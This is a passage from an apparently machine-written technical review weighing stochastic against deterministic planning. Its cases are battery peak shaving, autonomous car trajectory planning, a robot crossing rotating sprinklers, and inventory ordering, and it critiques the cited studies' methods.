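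The MPC controller did best on ordinary days, but the rules did better on days with the highest peaks. The CVaR-tuned rule did best at the 95th and 99th percentiles. This held when battery sizes were chosen by assuming perfect foresight, but the two rules performed about equally well when the sizes were chosen using the rule itself.

The two rules have the same form, so comparing them is a fair test of risk preference. The comparison with MPC is less fair because the MPC controller minimised the squared demand over the next 24 hours, whereas the customer pays for the highest peak of the month. The controller might have done better with the same single forecast and a more suitable objective.

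### Cars and moving hazards

In *Continuous-time optimal control for trajectory planning under uncertainty*, Valli, Zhang and Lisser (2024) simulated 200 driving scenarios in which a car had to stay at least 5 metres from another vehicle, whose position it could measure only with error. Deterministic planners broke the distance limit so often that the researchers dropped them from the later experiments. Planners with a chance constraint, meant to keep the distance with 95% probability, did much better. One that planned in continuous time had no violations in more than 180 scenarios, and one that used discrete steps had none in more than 150.

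This is weak evidence for stochastic planning, because the deterministic planners had no safety margin. The measurement errors were normally distributed with a constant spread, so a correct chance constraint would add a fixed distance. With a spread of 1 metre in each direction and the paper's measure of distance, it would add about 2.3 metres. A deterministic planner that aimed for 7.3 metres instead of 5 would make the same plan.

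The constraint formulas in the paper limit the chance of keeping the distance to at most 95%, when they should make it at least 95%. As written, they would force the car to stay within about 4.9 metres of the other vehicle. This may be a misprint, since the simulated cars usually kept apart. The paper also measures distance by adding the signed differences in the two coordinates, so a vehicle 5 metres ahead and 5 metres to one side can count as being at distance zero.

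*Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on a simulated robot that had to cross a field of rotating sprinklers without getting wet. The sprinklers turned at a constant speed in half of the experiments and at randomly varying speeds in the other half. The table shows results over 1,000 runs in which the robot could see the whole field.

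| Sprinklers | Planner | Success | Path length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | A*, a deterministic search | 100% | 114 | 39 s before the run |
| Constant | Trained policy | 85% | 135 | 0.003 s per decision |
| Random | Tree search, 0.01 s | 14% | 121 | 0.01 s per decision |
| Random | Tree search, 1 s | 76% | 199 | 1 s per decision |
| Random | Trained policy | 76% | 152 | 0.003 s per decision |

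The deterministic search was clearly best when the sprinklers were predictable and it had time to finish. When they were random, the tree search, which sampled possible sprinkler movements, needed one second per decision to match the trained policy. The policy decided faster, but training it took about 100 hours, which the table does not include.

The researchers did not test a deterministic replanner on the random sprinklers. They argue that replacing a random process with a fixed prediction makes a planner fragile. But a sprinkler's speed changed only slightly at each step. A planner that assumes the current speed will continue would typically misjudge the sprinkler's angle by about 4° after five steps and 27° after 20. A replanner could therefore have forecast the nearest dangers well, but not a crossing that takes more than 100 steps. Computing time might have been the larger obstacle.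 When the robot could see only part of the field and the speeds were constant, A*'s slowest replanning step in each run took nearly six seconds on average.

*Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) presents a method that predicts several possible paths for each nearby vehicle and gives them to a trained driving policy. Adrien (2026) reported in *Conduite autonome* that a car using this method collided in 0.1% of simulated highway runs, compared with 0.7% to 2.7% for rival methods. During emergency braking, the rates were 1.0% for the new method and about 24% for two rivals. In traffic that was 50% denser, they were 0.3% and 1.8%.

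These figures don't show that stochastic planning beats deterministic planning. The main test compared the method with four other learning methods, which had presumably also trained on many simulated runs. The study attributes its results in emergencies to trajectory prediction combined with physical safety constraints, so the benefit of predicting several paths is unclear. Adrien mentions no risk parameter. The car drives cautiously at least partly because its reward penalizes collisions, so an engineer who wanted more caution would probably have to change those penalties and retrain it.

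### When modelling chance pays

Modelling chance helps most clearly when a controller can't undo a bad outcome. The climber on the roof is the extreme case, but the swapping station shows the same pattern within a single experiment. If the station buys electricity at a bad price, it can make up some of the loss by trading differently over the next few hours, but no later decision can help a driver who arrived and found no charged battery. This may be why modelling chance greatly reduced shortages but hardly changed the cost.

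Modelling chance also helps when ordering too much and ordering too little lose different amounts. In the shop example, an unsold unit loses 6 and a missed sale loses 4, so ordering the mean demand doesn't maximize mean profit. If stock cost 5 per unit, both mistakes would lose 5 and every order from 50 to 150 would have a mean profit of 250, so the value of the stochastic solution would be zero even if the order couldn't be changed later. A risk-averse owner would still benefit from a stochastic planner, because an order of 50 would earn 250 for certain, while an order of 100 would earn either 0 or 500. A risk-averse operator therefore can't assume that planning on the mean is safe just because the value of the stochastic solution is low.

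Frequent replanning reduces the benefit of stochastic planning if the controller detects problems in time to respond. Guo and colleagues' controllers replanned every hour, yet the deterministic one still had 135 hours with a shortage, because charging takes time and demand can surge before the batteries are ready. The benefit therefore depends on how quickly the controller can correct a mistake as well as how often it replans.

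A stochastic planner can also do worse than a deterministic one if its probability estimates are poor or it has too little time to plan. Overly wide scenarios led the swapping station to hold back too many batteries, and a hundredth of a second was far too short for the tree search in the sprinkler example. In such cases, an engineer may gain more from a better forecast, a tuned reserve or a policy trained in advance.
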